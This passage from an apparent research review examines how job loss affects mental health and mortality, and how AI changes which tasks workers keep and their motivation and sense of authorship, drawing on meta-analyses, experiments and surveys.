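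Paul and colleagues tested the theory by combining the results of 106 studies, most of them from Australia, Europe and North America. The table shows how much more of each thing employed people reported than unemployed people did, in standard deviations (0.1 is a small gap and 0.8 a large one). The last column shows how many standard deviations better a person's mental health tends to be if she has one standard deviation more of that thing and the same amount of the other five.

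| What a job supplies | Gap between employed and unemployed | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the results gives a rough prediction. Unemployed people's mental health should be about 0.46 standard deviations worse than employed people's, and lack of money should account for a little under a third of the difference.

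That split is only a guide, because it is based on correlations. Depression can make people feel useless and lose track of the day even if they have a job. The results for status depend heavily on the questionnaire, since status correlates with mental health at 0.44 on one widely used scale and 0.17 on another. All six things together explain only 19% of the differences in mental health between people.

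Homemakers didn't differ significantly from employed people on any of the six, which seems to count against Jahoda's view that only paid work supplies enough of them. Paul and colleagues reply that many modern homemakers are on parental leave and still have a job to go back to.

### Separating the lost income from the rest

Unemployed people are poorer than employed people, and money worries alone can make anyone miserable. To separate the two, researchers use panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year, and estimate an equation like

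life satisfaction = person's usual level + a × income + b × unemployed + effect of other circumstances

where "unemployed" is 1 in years when the person has no job and 0 in years when she has one. The equation compares each person with herself in other years, so it doesn't mistake a gloomy temperament for an effect of unemployment. The number b is the change in her satisfaction when she loses her job but her income stays the same.

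In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) analyzed how Germans aged 50 and over rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. With income held constant, men were 0.64 points less satisfied in most spells of unemployment than when they had a job, and 0.29 points less satisfied in spells that ended in retirement. For women, the drops were 0.16 points, which could be due to chance, and 0.25 points.

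These figures may include some worry about money, because someone who loses a job can expect lower pay for years, which this year's income doesn't reflect. But Hetschko and colleagues also hold health constant, so their figures leave out any unhappiness that unemployment causes by making people ill.

Another problem, which panel surveys don't fully solve, is that people may lose their jobs because they are unwell. In *Psychische Folgen von Arbeitsplatzverlust und Arbeitslosigkeit* (2016), a review of the research, Paul, Zechmann and Moser report that people who lost a job during a study had already been more distressed than those who kept theirs. Studies of factory closures avoid this problem because healthy and unwell workers lose their jobs together. These studies find only slightly weaker effects on mental health than other studies do, so earlier illness can't explain most of the harm.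 But workers in a closure also lose their pay, so these studies measure the whole effect of losing a job, including the effect of lost pay.

### Mental health and mortality

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people's mental health was on average 0.51 standard deviations worse than employed people's, close to the 0.46 predicted from Jahoda's functions. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people.

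Mental health got worse when people lost a job and improved when they found another. Much of this harm should therefore be temporary for displaced workers who find work again, though their pay can stay lower for a decade or more. They may still be less satisfied than before, because people who have been unemployed worry more about becoming unemployed again.

Among people who stayed out of work, distress rose steeply over the first nine months. In the second year it settled at a lower level, but still well above that of employed people. A few studies suggest it rises again after about two and a half years.

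Mortality records don't depend on how people answer a questionnaire. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter linked the Pennsylvania earnings records that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan had used to US death records from 1980 to 2006. They identified displaced workers much as those researchers had, but studied only men, and compared them with similar men who hadn't been displaced.

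The displaced men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after the job loss, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If 4 in 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, this means two to four extra deaths per 1,000 in the first year and about one every two years by the twentieth. A man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy if the increase lasted for the rest of his life. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age showed little effect.

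Because firms might have dismissed their least healthy workers, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting both the workers who stayed and those who left. The results were consistent with their main estimate.

Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower average earnings could explain 50% to 75% of the long-run increase in deaths, and less steady earnings another 20% to 25%. The four-term account already includes lower earnings as a loss of labour income, so adding the full value of the lost years of life would count part of the same loss twice. The causes of the jump in deaths in the first year are harder to separate, because shock, unemployment and the sudden drop in income come at once.

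The size of the effect may also depend on the place and time. Pennsylvania was in a severe recession, and American workers can lose their health insurance along with their job. In Europe, where workers often have universal health insurance and usually lose less pay, the results are mixed. A Swedish study found more deaths for up to four years after workplaces closed, but a Finnish one found no increase.

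### Paid work compared with the same amount of cash

An experiment can separate work from pay more directly by giving some people a job and others the same money without one. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) quote a woman from Marienthal who longed to return to the factory, and not only for the pay, because she said a person shut up at home alone "isn't really alive". They ran such an experiment in Bangladesh, in camps for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who can't legally take formal jobs there.

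Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups for eight weeks. One group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a five-minute survey. Another received 450 taka a week for answering the same survey. The third group had a job that paid 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, or about 450 taka a week. Four times each working day, these workers walked around their part of the camp and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day.

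An index of depression, stress, self-worth and other measures of well-being improved by 0.21 units in the group with jobs and by 0.06 in the group that received the cash. The 0.06 improvement could be due to chance. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. A year of weekly counselling for refugee mothers in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

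At the end of the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week but said they couldn't pay everyone the old wage. About 70% were willing to work that week for no pay. More than half of all the workers preferred the unpaid work to 200 taka for answering a short survey. These workers therefore valued a week of the job, apart from its pay, at more than 200 taka, which was 44% of their old weekly wage.

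It is less clear why the job helped. Keeping people busy doesn't seem to be the main reason, because workers and cash recipients reported spending their days similarly, and people who had been more idle beforehand gained no more than others. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts to add structure made no difference either. But well-being fell with each day since the last shift, so people must have benefited from doing the work and not just from being able to say they had a job.

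The strongest clue is how people ranked themselves against the relative they most respected. Workers ranked themselves higher than cash recipients did. The difference came almost entirely from the men, who ranked themselves higher if they had a job and lower if they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

The job was part-time, the employer was kind and the camp offered almost no other work, so the benefits could be smaller elsewhere. Getting two months of light work after having none is also quite different from losing a career.

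### Retiring from unemployment

Retirement is another way to test why unemployment makes people suffer. When unemployed people retire, their days stay much the same, but they are no longer expected to have a job. If retiring helps them, they were probably suffering at least partly because they and others expected them to work, and not only because they had nothing to do and nobody to see.

Hetschko and colleagues followed 2,804 Germans into retirement, using annual surveys from 1984 to 2009. Those who had been working were as satisfied after retiring as before, at about 7.2 out of 10. The satisfaction of the 696 who had been unemployed for at least two years rose from 6.1 to 6.5. Their incomes also rose by about 6%, which could explain some of this gain. But after allowing for income, health and other changes, men who had been unemployed gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a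 job. Women benefited only if they had also been unemployed earlier in their lives.

Retirees who had been unemployed remained less satisfied than other retirees. Many of them had already been less satisfied while they were working, and their ratings returned fully to their own earlier level.

Hetschko and colleagues conclude that the social norm to work is the only cause of lasting unhappiness among the unemployed, and that the loss of activity, time structure and company matters little in the long run. Paul and colleagues' results partly support this. Retired people reported far less social contact and activity than employed people (about one standard deviation less of each), but almost the same status.

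"Solely" is too strong, though, because retirement also brings a secure pension and ends worries about whether a job will ever turn up. Hetschko and colleagues allow for whether people had been looking for work, but not for these worries.

Their result also seems to conflict with the camp experiment, in which cash did little for people who still had no job. This may be because the studies measured different things. Hetschko and colleagues asked only about satisfaction with life as a whole, which people judge against some standard. In the camp, life satisfaction was the only part of the index that rose significantly with cash as well as with work, while depression and self-worth improved much more with work. An earlier study that Hetschko and colleagues cite also found a difference between how people judge their lives and how they feel. Long-term unemployed people were much less satisfied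 with their lives than employed people, but they felt about as good over the course of a day because they spent more time on things they enjoyed.

Social expectations and useful activity probably both matter, and their importance probably changes with age. Suppose AI ends the careers of two translators, aged 63 and 30, and both receive the same income, which is enough to live on. The older one can call herself retired, and her friends will probably congratulate her. The younger one will often have to explain why she doesn't work. If expectations were all that mattered, only the younger one would suffer, but if people also need to do something useful for others, the older one may miss that too.

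### Losing a job to a machine or to another person

The reason for losing a job may also affect how the loss feels. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, including experiments in which people imagined a firm replacing its staff with either new employees or robots.

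*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that when participants imagined other people losing their jobs, 67% preferred the firm to hire new people rather than use robots. When they imagined losing their own job, only 40% did.

Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that people judge their own worth mainly by comparing themselves with other people. If the insurer had replaced Nadia with a faster claims handler, she might have concluded that she was bad at her job. Being replaced by software gives her less reason to think that, just as few people feel stupid for doing sums more slowly than a calculator.

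The same people saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future. Nadia could hope to outdo a human rival or find an employer who preferred her, but a machine's advantage looks permanent. Boston University's research summary, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), reports that in the experiments the threat to self-worth weighed more heavily than worry about the future. The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that the pattern also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed.

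Most of these results come from imagined situations, and people often predict their own feelings badly. People may also compare themselves more readily with generative AI than with a factory robot, so a writer who loses work to software that produces fluent prose may take it more personally than a packer replaced by a mechanical arm. Many firms will keep one employee who uses AI and dismiss another. The Munich researchers tested a similar case and found that replacement by a person who relied on technology such as AI also threatened self-worth less.

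### What carries over to AI

Researchers have collected almost no data on the mental health or mortality of people who lost their jobs to AI. The Goldman Sachs studies of displaced workers cover their pay and the time they took to find work, but not their health. Few people are known to have lost a job to AI so far, and effects on mortality like those in Pennsylvania would take decades to measure.

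The older evidence is a reasonable guide to what a long spell without work does to someone, whatever the cause. It is a weaker guide to how severe the effects of losing work to AI will be, partly because these job losses have so far been scattered, whereas in Marienthal the whole village lost its work at once. A secretary who loses her job to AI may be the only unemployed person she knows, which could make being unemployed harder. Hetschko and colleagues cite research showing that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people in Britain narrows when regional unemployment rises, and later studies found the same in Germany, Australia and South Africa.

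However, McKee-Ryan and colleagues (2005) combined 104 studies in *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* and found that the unemployment rate made no difference to how much unemployment affected mental health. Comparing studies from different times and places is less precise than comparing regions of one country, so the regional evidence is probably better. If the regional evidence is right, AI layoffs would hurt each person less if they became common, though they would hurt more people.

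According to Paul, Zechmann and Moser, unemployed people who think they lost their job through their own fault have worse mental health. When a factory closes, nobody needs to blame themselves, but a firm that adopts AI may dismiss four people out of ten, and those four may well wonder why it kept the other six. The experiments on robots suggest that people blame themselves less if they believe the technology replaced them, but workers lose that explanation when their employer calls the cuts a restructuring.

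Unemployed people who expect to find work soon are healthier than those who don't. Losing a job to AI may therefore do more harm than an ordinary layoff, because someone whose skill has lost its value everywhere has less to hope for. But a study of unemployed German workers found that those who at first expected to find a job quickly, and didn't, later felt worse than those who had been pessimistic from the start. Reassuring a displaced translator that the market will recover could do harm if it doesn't.

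The average effects of unemployment may overstate what the workers most vulnerable to AI would suffer. Most of the workers who are both highly exposed to AI and badly placed to cope with losing a job are women in clerical work, and Paul and Moser found that unemployment distressed men and blue-collar workers more than women and white-collar workers. That difference may have shrunk since many of the studies they reviewed appeared, though, as more households have come to depend on a woman's pay.

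The effect of unemployment is hardest to measure in young people who never get a first job, because they have no earlier period of work for comparison. Paul, Zechmann and Moser report that the mental health of school leavers improved when they found work or continued their education, and stayed the same when they became unemployed. An unemployed graduate may therefore show no decline, but she misses an improvement she would otherwise have had. A study that only compared her mental health before and after graduation would not detect this loss.

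## Whether AI takes the tedious tasks or the valued ones

The value of a job to someone who keeps it depends partly on which of its tasks AI takes over. Optimists expect AI to remove drudgery, so that a nurse spends less time on records and more with patients. Pessimists expect it to take the interesting work first, because it is good at writing and drawing, and to leave people to correct its output. In the four-term account, optimists predict a gain in the non-monetary value of work and pessimists predict a loss, even for someone whose pay doesn't change.

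### How workers rate the tasks AI could do

For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks from their own occupations. The researchers took the tasks from O\*NET and kept only those that at least three workers knew very well, which left 171 tasks in 22 occupations. Workers answered 33 questions about each task on a five-point scale. Some questions asked whether the task felt pointless or served only to satisfy bureaucracy, and others asked whether it needed new ideas, made the worker happy, left room to decide how to do it, or helped build relationships.

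Because 171 tasks are too few to represent the whole economy, Ranjit and colleagues then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o answer the same questions in the role of a worker, for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. Among these, they compared 3,179 computer-based tasks that were likely to be exposed to AI with 2,349 that were not, allowing for differences between occupations. They measured exposure by matching AI patents to tasks, so it reflects what people have invented rather than what workers use.

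Seven of the 33 questions showed a gap of at least 0.1 points, the smallest that Ranjit and colleagues counted as meaningful.

| The task... | Rating of exposed tasks minus rating of less exposed tasks |
|---|---|
| needs new ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| makes me feel happy and positive | +0.13 |
| leaves me free to decide how to do it | +0.11 |
| makes me feel socially supported | −0.11 |
| helps me build relationships | −0.15 |
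| requires responding to others' emotions | −0.21 |
| benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

Creative tasks such as an art director's first layout for a page are more exposed to AI than tasks such as counselling a troubled student. Ranjit and colleagues warn that the central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from gaps this small. The largest is less than a third of a point, or about 0.23 standard deviations. But the results also count against the optimistic view that AI mainly reaches drudgery. If it did, exposed tasks should have felt more pointless than the others, yet none of the five questions about pointlessness showed a meaningful gap in either direction.

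### How far to trust a model's ratings

The figures in the table depend on how well GPT-4o imitated workers' ratings. Its ratings differed from those of the human raters by 1.1 points on average, slightly more than the human raters differed from one another (about 1.0). But that typical error is several times larger than the gaps in the table. Averaging over thousands of tasks cancels random errors but not a consistent bias, such as rating anything that involves design as creative.

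Ranjit and colleagues also tested whether adding the model as an extra rater made the ratings of each task more consistent. Their measure of agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.74, but it still rose by 0.08 when they randomly shuffled the model's ratings across tasks. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came from adding a steady rater of any kind, which makes this check much less reassuring.

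A better test uses only people's ratings. These agreed with the model's on every question in the table except creativity, which has the largest gap. Ranjit and colleagues think the workers underestimated how novel their tasks were. It seems at least as likely that the model overestimated it, since the workers do these tasks and the model had little more than a job title and a short description.

Other attempts to use models in place of people have gone badly. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, the survey company Verasight questioned 2,000 US adults and had a language model guess each person's answers from their demographic traits. The model failed to reproduce the pattern of answers to either political or non-political questions. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, warns that simulated answers understate how much people disagree. Rating a task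 is different from giving a political opinion, but disagreement matters for task ratings too, because one person's favourite task can be another's chore. The gaps for happiness and freedom, which the human ratings support, deserve more weight than the one for creativity.

### What workers want to hand over

Even if AI can do the tasks people enjoy, people might keep those and hand over the rest. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) examines this using only human ratings of the same 171 tasks. Its pointlessness score combines the five questions that draw on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". When a task scored one standard deviation higher, workers' desire for AI to do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought tasks they rated as more pointless needed less human involvement.

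Survey respondents made these distinctions within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' vital signs less so. Ghia and colleagues add that some tasks, such as paperwork that holds somebody accountable, can feel pointless and still matter.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, larger survey by a team at Stanford University. Between January and May 2025, the team surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, covering 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it.

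Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above 3 for 46% of the tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. Workers were somewhat less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28). Among ratings of 3 or more, 69% came with freeing up time for high-value work as a reason. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17% of tasks. One wanted help with repetitive parts of the workflow but "no content creation".

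Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate how well current AI could do each task. Combining the two sets of ratings gives four zones:

| | AI can do the task | AI can't yet do it well |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| **Workers don't want it automated** | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

The researchers used a language model to match start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a US investor, to the tasks in the survey, to see where companies were putting their effort. They found that 41% of the matches fell in the two zones in the bottom row. That figure counts start-ups rather than their spending, and it covers only one investor's portfolio. The number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between the zones. Founders seem to have ignored workers' wishes, but there is no sign that they targeted the tasks people wanted to keep.

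The experts' ratings are more than a year and a half old, and AI agents have improved a lot since. Many "low priority" tasks have probably moved into the "red light" zone. If so, workers who want to keep those tasks can no longer rely on AI being bad at them and depend on their employers to take their wishes into account.

People's preferences seem to have changed less. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 uses of AI agents at work and in everyday life. People wanted less automation of an activity if they worried that losing it would make their lives less fulfilling, and more if they trusted the agent or expected to save money. Those open to some automation also described how they would like the AI to work. They wanted help or collaboration in 66% of answers and wanted the AI to carry out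 the task in 48%, with some answers including both. They explicitly kept approval or the final say for themselves in only 9%. Everyone in the sample had used AI before, so people who avoid it are missing.

### Whether AI now threatens the more satisfying occupations

Before generative AI, the occupations that looked easiest to automate were also the less satisfying ones. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is still true across 417 occupations. They scored each occupation by averaging the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought their work made the world a better place, using a survey of 2.7 million people by the salary-data company Payscale. They compared these scores with two estimates, from 2013 and 2023, of how far machines could do the work.

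With the 2013 estimates, an occupation that computers were certain to take over scored about 17 percentage points lower than one they could never take over. With the 2023 estimates, which measure the share of tasks that language models and related software could speed up by at least half, a fully exposed occupation scored about 5 points higher than an unexposed one. The 2013 estimates explained 27% of the variation in scores, compared with 1% for the 2023 estimates.

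Both comparisons use the same satisfaction answers, which Payscale collected from 2013 to 2015. Only the estimates of what machines can do differ, and the two sets of estimates measure different things. The results are good evidence that dull occupations are no longer the obvious targets, but weak evidence that satisfying ones are now more exposed to AI, because the link explains only 1% of the variation.

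Scores for whole occupations also can't show whether a teacher will hand over the marking or the lesson planning.

### Who chooses, and what fills the time

Optimists and pessimists can't settle their argument by measuring exposure, because someone still has to choose which tasks to hand over. According to Ranjit and colleagues, a manager, a software vendor or a technical team usually makes that choice, often under pressure to improve efficiency, and workers with little bargaining power have the least say. Developers may not share workers' priorities either. The 197 developers in the study planned politer and stricter systems than workers wanted. Ranjit and colleagues recommend that organisations consult workers, or bargain with their unions, over which groups of tasks to automate. Freelancers may have less freedom than they seem to, because a client who pays only for correcting a machine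 draft has in effect already chosen to automate the drafting.

Exposure also leaves out what people do with the time they save. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people, eight each from IT, restaurants and bars, and medicine, and asked them to imagine working with an AI of their choice. Five of the IT workers and five of the doctors expected shorter hours. Six of the restaurant and bar workers expected no change, because customers would still arrive when they liked. One IT worker said hours would fall only if the amount of work stayed the same, and another expected employers to demand more once everyone became more productive.

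The three groups also disagreed about how interesting the remaining work would be. Six IT workers expected AI to take the monotonous parts and leave them with new problems. Half of the doctors expected to be less mentally engaged. So did half of the restaurant and bar workers, some of whom thought a dull job would become duller. The interviews took place in early 2024, when few of the interviewees outside IT had used AI at work, so they are better evidence of what people value in their jobs than of how AI will change those jobs.

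Losing only the easy tasks can also hurt workers. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study of an organisation that automated its simplest customer-service requests. The employees found more meaning in the emotional support they now gave, but they missed the "take-a-breather" tasks because the remaining work was psychologically heavy.

### An illustrator's week

Suppose Clara illustrates children's books for a studio on a fixed salary and works 40 hours a week. AI could do part of every task she has, so her exposure is the same no matter who decides how to use it. The table gives hypothetical figures for how much an hour of each task is worth to her in money, excluding her pay, compared with an hour of work she feels neutral about.

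| Hypothetical example | Value of an hour | Before AI | Clara chooses | The studio chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing ideas | +€5 | 10 hours | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| Drawing | +€4 | 14 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Preparing files for print | −€3 | 10 hours | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Email and invoices | −€4 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Checking and correcting AI output | −€2 | 0 hours | 2 hours | 14 hours |
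| **Value of the week apart from pay** | | **+€52** | **+€133** | **−€70** |

If Clara chooses what AI does, she gives it most of the files and email, and after two hours of checking she has ten more hours for ideas and drawing. If the studio chooses, it has AI generate the pictures and takes on more books, which bring more files and email. Over a 46-week year, Clara gains about €3,700 in non-monetary value from her own choice and loses about €5,600 from the studio's. The studio may still be acting sensibly, because it sells more books. It could make up for her loss with a €5,600 raise, but it doesn't have to.

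Choosing which tasks AI takes would gain Clara little if the studio decided how she used the time saved. Suppose she handed her files and email to AI, and the studio had her spend the ten hours she saved preparing other illustrators' files. She would then spend 13 hours a week preparing files, and her week would be worth €59 apart from pay, only €7 more than before AI.

The example assumes that every hour of drawing is worth the same to her, although the twentieth is probably less fun than the first. It also assumes that using AI doesn't change how she feels about the work she keeps, but experiments suggest it can. Her colleague Ben, who dreads a blank page and likes tidying up existing pictures, might prefer the week the studio chose.

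## How working with AI changes motivation and the sense of authorship

Experiments suggest that people who use AI for one task often find the next one duller and feel less like the author of what the AI helped them make. The example of Clara's week left out the first effect, because it valued an hour of drawing at €4 whether or not she had spent the previous hour working with AI. Surveys of whole workforces, however, find little difference in job satisfaction between people who use AI and people who don't.

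### Three needs and the feeling of authorship

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable, rather than for the pay. Many of the studies explain it with self-determination theory, in which motivation depends on three needs: autonomy (feeling that one acts by one's own choice), competence (feeling able to do things well), and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Nikolova and colleagues describe meaningful work as work that meets these needs.

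Handing a task to AI can strengthen or weaken a worker's motivation and sense of authorship. A translator who decides to have AI compile a glossary is still choosing how she works. If her agency sends her a machine draft, most of the wording is already set before she starts.

AI can also raise or lower her feeling of competence. It may help her finish a legal text she otherwise could not have. But praise for a text she hardly wrote is weak evidence of her skill, and watching software produce the text in seconds may make that skill seem less special.

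Her sense of relatedness could grow if she spends the time she saves talking to clients, or shrink if she stops asking the colleague at the next desk about idioms. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2022) in which 104 people imagined organising a large company meeting with either a human colleague or an AI system. Participants rated working with the AI as less motivating and less meaningful, and tended to see it as a tool or a subordinate.

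Psychologists call the feeling that a piece of work is one's own "psychological ownership". According to *The convergence paradox*, a theoretical article, it comes from putting something of oneself into the work, controlling it and knowing it closely. Someone who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot does little of any of these. The article cites experiments on the "ghostwriter effect", in which people felt less ownership of text they had produced with AI even when they formally claimed to be its author. The feeling came back only as they put more effort into the text themselves.

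### Better work, then a duller next task

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people in total. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone (Braun, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, 2025).

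Wu and colleagues summarised the results in an article for managers, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *Research*. Performance reviews written with AI were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails were warmer. But when people who had used AI moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. People who worked without AI throughout stayed about the same. These percentages are changes in survey ratings, so an 11% fall would take a motivation rating of 5 out of 7 to about 4.5.

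Wu and colleagues think that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what makes it satisfying. They also found that people felt less in control while using AI, but regained that feeling when they went back to working alone on a second task. People reported being bored during the second task, so a lack of control at that point can't explain the boredom.

A simpler explanation is that writing an email by hand feels slow after AI has produced one in seconds. If so, the boredom affects people who keep switching between assisted and unassisted work, and it would shrink if AI helped with everything. If people are bored because they have lost a challenge, using AI for everything would make the boredom worse. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right, because the people who had used AI did their second task alone.

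The effect on Clara could be modest. If using AI lowered the value of each hour she spends on ideas and drawing by 11%, the week she chose for herself would be worth about €117 apart from pay instead of €133. That is still more than twice the €52 her week was worth before AI. The 11% is only an illustration, because motivation ratings don't convert directly into euros. She would be worse off than before AI only if her hours on ideas and drawing lost more than half their value.

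### Copying a text or drafting it first

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. Lee, Yin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning*, an experiment with 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management. The researchers randomly assigned each person to do a writing task typical of their job without AI, by copying and pasting an AI's text, or by writing a draft first and then refining it with AI. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI.

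According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, people who had copied from AI in the first task felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text afterward than people who had written by hand. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work without AI and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. But they enjoyed the task more and were happier with the result, by up to 29%.

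When the people who had copied wrote the second text by hand, their enjoyment dropped sharply, and they were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written both texts by hand. Their confidence and sense of meaning were also still lower. The people who had drafted first felt about as much ownership, confidence and meaning as those who had never used AI, and drafting first also protected them from the later drop in satisfaction.

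The drop in ownership is unsurprising, because people who copied a text were right to think it wasn't theirs. The drop in confidence is more worrying, because their ability to write hadn't changed. Yin, one of the researchers, says people see for themselves that AI does the task well and could replace them. The researchers also suggest that the loss is hard to undo, because it was still there after the second task. But the session took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the experiment can't show how people felt the next day.

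The pleasure of copying from AI may matter most in practice, because workers who go by how a task feels at the time will tend to copy. An employer who surveys staff soon after introducing AI may hear mostly good news, since the costs appear only later, when people have to work without it.

Lee and colleagues also surveyed 270 people about their real work and found the same patterns in tasks other than writing. The survey can't show whether copying or self-doubt came first, because people who already doubt their ability may be quicker to copy. The same limitation applies to a study described by Asianet Newsable, in which people who questioned, adjusted or rejected AI's suggestions felt more confident and had a stronger sense of ownership of their ideas. But another experiment, reported in the conference poster *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), compared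 AI-assisted and manual work among 408 participants. It found that AI reduced both meaning and ownership, though less so for people who were very satisfied with their jobs.

Zhang and Amos (2026), whose work Nikolova and colleagues summarise, interviewed digital artists and identified two common ways of splitting work with AI. In "prompting", the artist writes instructions and the AI makes the picture. In "mending", the AI makes the picture and the artist corrects it. They then ran three studies, in which 157, 166 and 379 Americans judged descriptions of creative work done in one of these ways or by a person alone.

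In all three studies, people rated the work involving AI as less meaningful. They thought it gave the worker less autonomy and fewer chances to use skills, which explained the lower ratings. The effect was strongest among people who value work mainly for its own sake. But the participants were imagining a job, and someone who has never prompted an image generator may underestimate how much choice doing so involves.

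Translators do similar mending when an agency sends them machine drafts. Lee and colleagues' third group did the reverse, making the first draft themselves and using AI to improve it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of ways to divide writing work, gives another reason to keep the early stage for the person. It reports that a passive role in early creative work can lower both the worker's satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out.

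This casts doubt on one remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, which is to have AI draft the outline of a performance review and the manager add personal insights. The manager would stay involved, but the AI would take the first step, which in these other studies was the one worth keeping. Their advice to start the day with demanding work of one's own and leave AI-assisted editing for later fits the evidence better, because people would less often go from AI-assisted work to solo work that seems dull by contrast.

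### How the feelings change with time

Most of the experiments last less than an hour, so they may miss changes that happen as people get used to new tools. In an early experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), 444 professionals did realistic writing tasks. Nikolova and colleagues report that access to ChatGPT made people faster, improved their work and raised their job satisfaction, but that the rise in satisfaction had disappeared two weeks later.

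Noy and Zhang's participants also became slightly more confident in their abilities, although they mostly used ChatGPT in place of their own effort. Lee and colleagues found the opposite among people who copied. One possible reason is that Noy and Zhang's participants decided for themselves how to use the tool, while Lee and colleagues told one group to copy. *If the Machine Is As Good As Me* (2024), a study of young professionals using ChatGPT, suggests another. Some of them felt that the real work was writing a good prompt, and they felt accomplished when they wrote a clever one. Others felt that ChatGPT had overshadowed their creative input and took less pride in the result. In exit interviews, none of them could quantify how much they had to contribute before the work felt like theirs.

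People can also come to feel more ownership with practice. In *Not Just Novelty* (2024), people repeatedly used an AI system to write "hooks", openings meant to catch a reader's interest. Their average rating of their ownership of the hooks rose from 4.28 out of 7 before they became familiar with the system to 5.21 afterwards.

The users behind that average had very different experiences. Four became more involved over time and felt more ownership, and one of them said, "My hard work pays off". Four became less involved and felt less ownership. Two let the system do more but still felt that the hooks were theirs, and two reported no change. With only twelve users, the study can show that people adapt in different ways but not which way is most common.

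Two longer-term surveys of employees who use AI at work reached opposite conclusions. In *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* (Wang and Li, 2026), 313 employees in China answered the same questions twice, a month apart. The questions about AI mainly covered heavy use, such as whether people used it for most of their job functions. Among people who started with the same levels of motivation and burnout, those whose AI use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.11 standard deviations lower on intrinsic motivation and 0.11 higher on burnout a month later.

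These effects are small, with AI use explaining only about 1% more of the variation in later burnout. Most of the change was in how effective people felt at work. Heavier users felt less effective (0.30 standard deviations), while their emotional exhaustion didn't change significantly. This lower sense of effectiveness matches the loss of confidence among people who copied AI text in the experiment.

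Wang and Li's results are tentative for other reasons too. Before they adjusted for people's starting points, AI use had no significant link with later motivation. They recruited whoever was easiest to reach, so the sample may not represent Chinese employees. In their main analysis, people who were already burned out also used more AI a month later, perhaps because it let them get through the day with less effort. That link was not significant in a second analysis, but if tired workers do turn to AI, that would be hard to distinguish from AI tiring them.

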